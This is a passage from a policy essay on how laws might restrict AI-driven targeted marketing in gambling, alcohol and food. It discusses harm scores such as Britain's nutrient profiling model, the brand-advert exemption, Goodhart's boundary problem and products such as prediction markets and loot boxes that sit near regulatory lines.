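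| Harm to others | 1.29 million deaths from second-hand smoke | About 156,000 road deaths caused by someone else's drinking, plus violence | 5.3% of British adults close to a gambler report severe consequences | Little direct harm | No estimate |

These figures are rough and come from different places and years. The 8% for alcohol is based on the WHO's estimate that 3.7% of the world's adults are dependent on alcohol and on a finding, cited in *The global epidemiology of alcohol-associated liver disease*, that 56% of adults don't drink.

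The gaps for gambling come partly from how researchers count harm. The Global Burden study does not include gambling as a risk. A government estimate for England puts gambling-related suicides at 117 to 496 a year. Browne and colleagues estimated in 2016 that gambling caused about as much loss of healthy life in the Australian state of Victoria as alcohol misuse and dependence. Most of that loss was among the many people with mild problems, so the result depends heavily on how much weight a mild problem gets.

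The harm from ultra-processed food is hard to measure because people who eat a lot of it differ from others in many ways. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction*, a position paper from an Italian nutrition association, cites an estimate that such food causes about 14% of premature deaths in the United States. But *Association of ultra-processed food consumption with all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of long-term studies as inconsistent. The category is also odd, since it includes some wholegrain bread as well as sweets and hot dogs.

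Gambling's rank changes the most from one measure of harm to another. It probably causes far fewer deaths than tobacco or alcohol. Gamblers are less likely to be dependent than drinkers, and possibly less likely than people who eat processed food or use social media. But sports betting in Connecticut is second only to cigarettes in the share of sales that comes from dependent customers.

Combining the measures doesn't settle the ranking, because somebody has to choose the weights. In 2010 Nutt, King and Phillips asked a panel of experts to score 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, to users and to others. Alcohol was rated the most harmful, with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55, while tobacco scored 26. On deaths alone, tobacco would have ranked as far more harmful than alcohol.

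For rules on AI targeting, the share of revenue from dependent customers seems the best measure, because it predicts whom a model trained to raise revenue will target. But the result depends on how legislators define the industry. Suppose a law applied stricter AI rules to any company that earns more than 30% of its revenue from problem gamblers. The Connecticut estimates attribute 51% of sports betting revenue to problem gamblers, so a sports betting company would be covered. If the company also ran a lottery with twice the revenue, 12.4% of it from problem gamblers, the combined share would be about 25% and the company would fall below the threshold. To prevent this, the law would need to apply the test to each product.

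Regulators could also require licensed gambling companies to match account records to a questionnaire about gambling problems, the method the Quebec researchers used. This would let regulators directly estimate the share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems. Brewers would find this much harder because they rarely know who drinks their beer.

### How Britain scores food

Britain has a law that depends on a numerical score for harm. Since 5 January 2026 companies may not advertise "less healthy" food and drink on television between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or in paid online adverts at any time. A product counts as less healthy if it falls into a listed category and scores badly on the nutrient profiling model, which the Food Standards Agency developed in 2004–05.

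The Department of Health's *Nutrient Profiling Technical Guidance* (2011) sets out how to score a product from the contents of 100g. A food gets up to ten points each for energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, and loses up to five each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. A food with 4 points or more counts as less healthy, as does a drink with 1 or more. A food with 11 or more points before deductions loses points for protein only if it is more than 80% fruit, vegetables and nuts.

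One of the guidance's examples is a fruit fromage frais, a sweet dairy dessert. The table also shows its score under an updated model that the government published in January 2026. The new model counts only "free" sugars, which include added sugar and the sugar in fruit purée but not the lactose in milk. The last column assumes that 9g of the dessert's sugar is free.

| Per 100g | Amount | Points, 2004–05 model | Points, updated model |
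|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 459 kJ | 1 | 1 |
| Saturated fat | 1.8g | 1 | 1 |
| Sugar | 13.4g | 2 | 9 |
| Sodium or salt | Almost none | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Fibre | 0.6g | 0 | 0 |
| Protein | 6.5g | −4 | 0, because the food has 11 bad points |
| **Total** | | **0** | **11** |

The dessert is easily healthy enough to advertise under the old model, but under the new one it scores nearly as badly as the guidance's vanilla ice cream does under the old one, which is 12. The recipe is the same, but the scientific advice on sugar has changed.

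That advice dates from 2015. Officials commissioned a review of the model in 2016 and consulted on a new version in 2018, according to the UK government's *UK nutrient profiling model* (2026). Eight years later, the old model is still the legal test for adverts. The Obesity Health Alliance, a campaign group, checked 68 products promoted at the ends of aisles in one Tesco and estimated that 45 would pass the old model but fail the new one (*The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model*, 2026). One shop is a small sample, but the example suggests that a harm score for AI marketing, where techniques change every year, would go out of date quickly.

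The score's main advantage is that a company can work it out before buying an advert. It also gives the company a reason to change the recipe. Gambling researchers have built comparable tools, such as ASTERIG (2011), which scores a game on features including how quickly one bet follows another. A law based on ASTERIG could restrict system B's fast bets during a match without restricting a weekly lottery draw.

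### The exemption for brands

The food model scores products, not industries, so a dairy company that sells both fromage frais and ice cream gets a separate score for each. The UK government deliberately kept it that way. In its *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions* (2025), ministers said they did not want to "pigeon-hole" brands as less healthy and hoped companies would improve their recipes.

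Under the UK's rules on less healthy food advertising, an advert for a brand is legal if it does not depict a specific less healthy product by picture, name, logo or character. A burger chain can advertise itself but not its bacon burger. The boundary has already caused disputes. In July 2026 the regulator banned an M&M's advert because of one of the brand's characters (Bhowmik, *M&M's character infringes UK food advert rules*, 2026). The rules also don't cover small companies, radio, newspapers or posters (Lewis Silkin, *ASA issues final guidance on less healthy food advertising restrictions*, 2025).

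The advertising technology company XR examined 210 British Christmas adverts and found that the share featuring identifiable less healthy products fell from 23% in 2024 to 2% in 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026). System1, a company that tests adverts, found that the predicted short-term effect on sales fell by 8.3% while the predicted long-term benefit to brands hardly changed, according to Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026). Retail Gazette's *Bite Back* (2026) reports that the charity Bite Back says fast food chains get around the rules through social media. Online, the ban covers only paid adverts, so chains can legally post on their own accounts.

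None of this measures what children eat. The government expected the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from British children's diets, or roughly 500 per child, which is less than two a day.

A similar exemption in an AI law for gambling would leave a serious gap. If the law banned personalised offers of risky bets but allowed messages about the brand, the betting company could use system A to send its 50 heavy losers a "we've missed you" message, which mentions no bet but might bring some of them back.

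### The boundary problem

Even a good harm score applies only to the products and companies that the law covers. Goodhart (2008) explained in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that a rule that constrains financial companies tends to make them less profitable than competitors just outside it, so business moves to those competitors. The regulated companies also tend to set up their own operations outside the rule.

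*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart co-wrote, gives a British example. In the early 1970s "fringe banks", which escaped the controls on ordinary banks, financed much of the country's property boom. When the property market collapsed in late 1973, so did the fringe banks, and the Bank of England had to organise a rescue. Parliament extended the rules to all banks in 1979. The report also warns that if a rule applies only above a certain size, companies will cluster just below that size. It recommends drawing the boundary where customers are unlikely to switch from one side to the other.

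Banking regulators can sometimes tolerate this movement. According to the report, British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office project, because British banks were then not at risk. A gambling regulator has less reason to be relieved, because the customers it is trying to protect move with the business.

How much business moves to avoid a rule should depend on how much the rule costs. In the worked example, a ban on personalised offers would cut the campaign's earnings by about 29%. That gives the company some reason to look for a way to avoid the rule, but much less than a ban on betting would.

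### Four products near the line

| Product | Why companies say it is outside the rules | Legal position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | Contracts on sports results are financial products | US appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Sweepstakes casinos | Players get the coins that win prizes free | Several US states ban them |
| Loot boxes | The prizes often have no official cash value | Illegal under Belgian gambling law, legal in Britain under industry guidelines |
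| Nicotine pouches | They contain no tobacco | Belgium bans their sale, and a British advertising ban is due in June 2027 |

Kalshi, the best-known American prediction market, sells contracts that pay out if, for example, a particular team wins. It argues that these are "swaps", financial contracts regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply. In August 2026 an appeals court sided with Nevada and held that trading sports contracts on Kalshi is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*, 2026). By November the appeals courts had split two to one, and three requests for review were pending at the Supreme Court (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). Utah had also charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state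 from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. In December Kalshi conceded that the courts disagree but asked the Supreme Court to wait for a new CFTC rule (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026).

As Goodhart's law would predict, the established bookmakers DraftKings and FanDuel both launched prediction market apps in December 2025. New York's proposed ban on AI-made offers would apply to the gambling commission's licensees, but a prediction market without a New York licence could keep sending such offers.

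In 2026, Connecticut legislators dropped their AI clause for sportsbooks and, in the same Act, ordered a study of prediction markets. The state had already told several companies to stop offering sports contracts, and the CFTC had sued it in response, according to Focus Gaming News' *Connecticut lawmakers approve new betting rules and prediction market review*. The legislators want a report by 1 February 2027 on use by people under 21, advertising to them, problem gambling, the most common contracts, and the effects on licensed companies' revenue and on their payments to the state. The consumer protection commissioner must consult the lottery and the two tribes that run casinos, all of which compete with prediction markets. The study's required topics do not include how the platforms use customer data to choose who gets an offer, which legislators would need to know to extend an AI rule to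 the platforms.

Sweepstakes casinos sell play money for slot-style games and add "free" coins that players can exchange for prizes, including cash. The companies say this is a promotion, like a competition on a cereal packet. Montana was the first state to ban them, in May 2025. Connecticut followed in June, with a unanimous vote and prison terms of up to five years (Legal Sports Report's *Connecticut Gov. Signs Sweepstakes Casino Ban*). New Jersey, California and New York banned them later that year, while Louisiana's governor vetoed a ban as unnecessary. Connecticut's legislators had to exempt grocery chains that offer store discounts as prizes, because a definition broad enough to cover the casinos also covered supermarkets.

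Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes, which give video game players random prizes, broke the law. But Xiao (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium still sold them, so moving a product inside the gambling industry's boundary achieves little if nobody enforces the rule. Dutch courts, by contrast, ruled in 2022 that the player packs in a football game did not need a gambling licence.

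Nicotine pouches, which users hold under the lip, show the same pattern in tobacco. Many laws define tobacco products by the plant, so a pouch with nicotine but no tobacco falls outside them. Some of the largest sellers are tobacco companies, which are now spending more on British adverts for nicotine products before the ban, according to Business Quarter's *Nicotine advertising expenditure rises ahead of ban* (2026).

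Regulators following Goodhart's advice might define each industry by what the customer does. Someone who wants to bet on tonight's match can easily switch from a bookmaker to a prediction market, but is unlikely to switch to a supermarket. A rule for "any product on which people stake money on an uncertain result" would cover prediction markets, sweepstakes casinos and most loot boxes. It would also cover raffles, insurance and shares, so it would need a list of exceptions, and companies would try to get onto the list.

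### Vendors and supermarkets

A rule for gambling companies can cover system A even though an outside vendor runs it. Connecticut's gaming law licenses some suppliers as well as operators, and its advertising rules cover material that appears "by or on behalf of" a licensee. The bookmaker is therefore responsible for its vendor's messages, and the same vendor can sell to a shoe shop without taking on gambling duties. An AI rule could copy the "by or on behalf of" wording.

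Supermarkets that sell alcohol are hard to classify. Suppose a chain sells £100 million of alcohol a year out of £2 billion in sales, while a brewery sells £40 million of beer and nothing else. If the law covers companies that earn most of their revenue from alcohol, it covers the brewery but misses the chain, which sells more than twice as much alcohol. If it covers any company that sells alcohol, the strict rules also apply to the chain's vouchers for nappies.

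The sensible solution is to regulate the promotion of alcohol, whoever does it. In England, a supermarket already needs a licence to sell alcohol, so the licence could include a condition on personalised wine vouchers without restricting vouchers for nappies. This rule would still be sector-specific, but it would cover activities rather than companies. It would also have prevented the lottery trick in the 30% example.

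### Where sorting by industry already works

Supporters of an industry tier can fairly reply that governments and companies routinely sort businesses by industry. Licensing is the clearest method, because a company either has a licence or doesn't. Card networks also give every merchant a four-digit code, and 7995 is the code for gambling. British banks use the codes to enforce a 2020 ban on gambling with credit cards, and many let customers block all gambling payments.

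The large advertising platforms have their own industry tiers. Google and Meta refuse tobacco adverts, accept online gambling adverts only from companies they have approved, and restrict alcohol adverts by country and age. Google also lets users choose to see fewer adverts for alcohol and gambling. The AI company OpenAI listed real-money gambling as a forbidden use of its products in its October 2025 usage policies, but it is less clear whether that stops a bookmaker from using its models to write marketing emails.

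So sorting by industry is practical, but a private company can do it more roughly than a legislature can, because an advertiser that Google rejects by mistake can complain or go elsewhere, whereas a company that the law wrongly places in a strict tier will sue. Platforms face the same boundary problem. In January 2026 Google began to accept American adverts from prediction markets authorised by the CFTC, the federal regulator. A prediction market can now advertise a contract on a match there without the state licence that a bookmaker needs to advertise a bet on it. If the Supreme Court sides with Kalshi, states will face the same gap, and only Congress or the CFTC will be able to close it.
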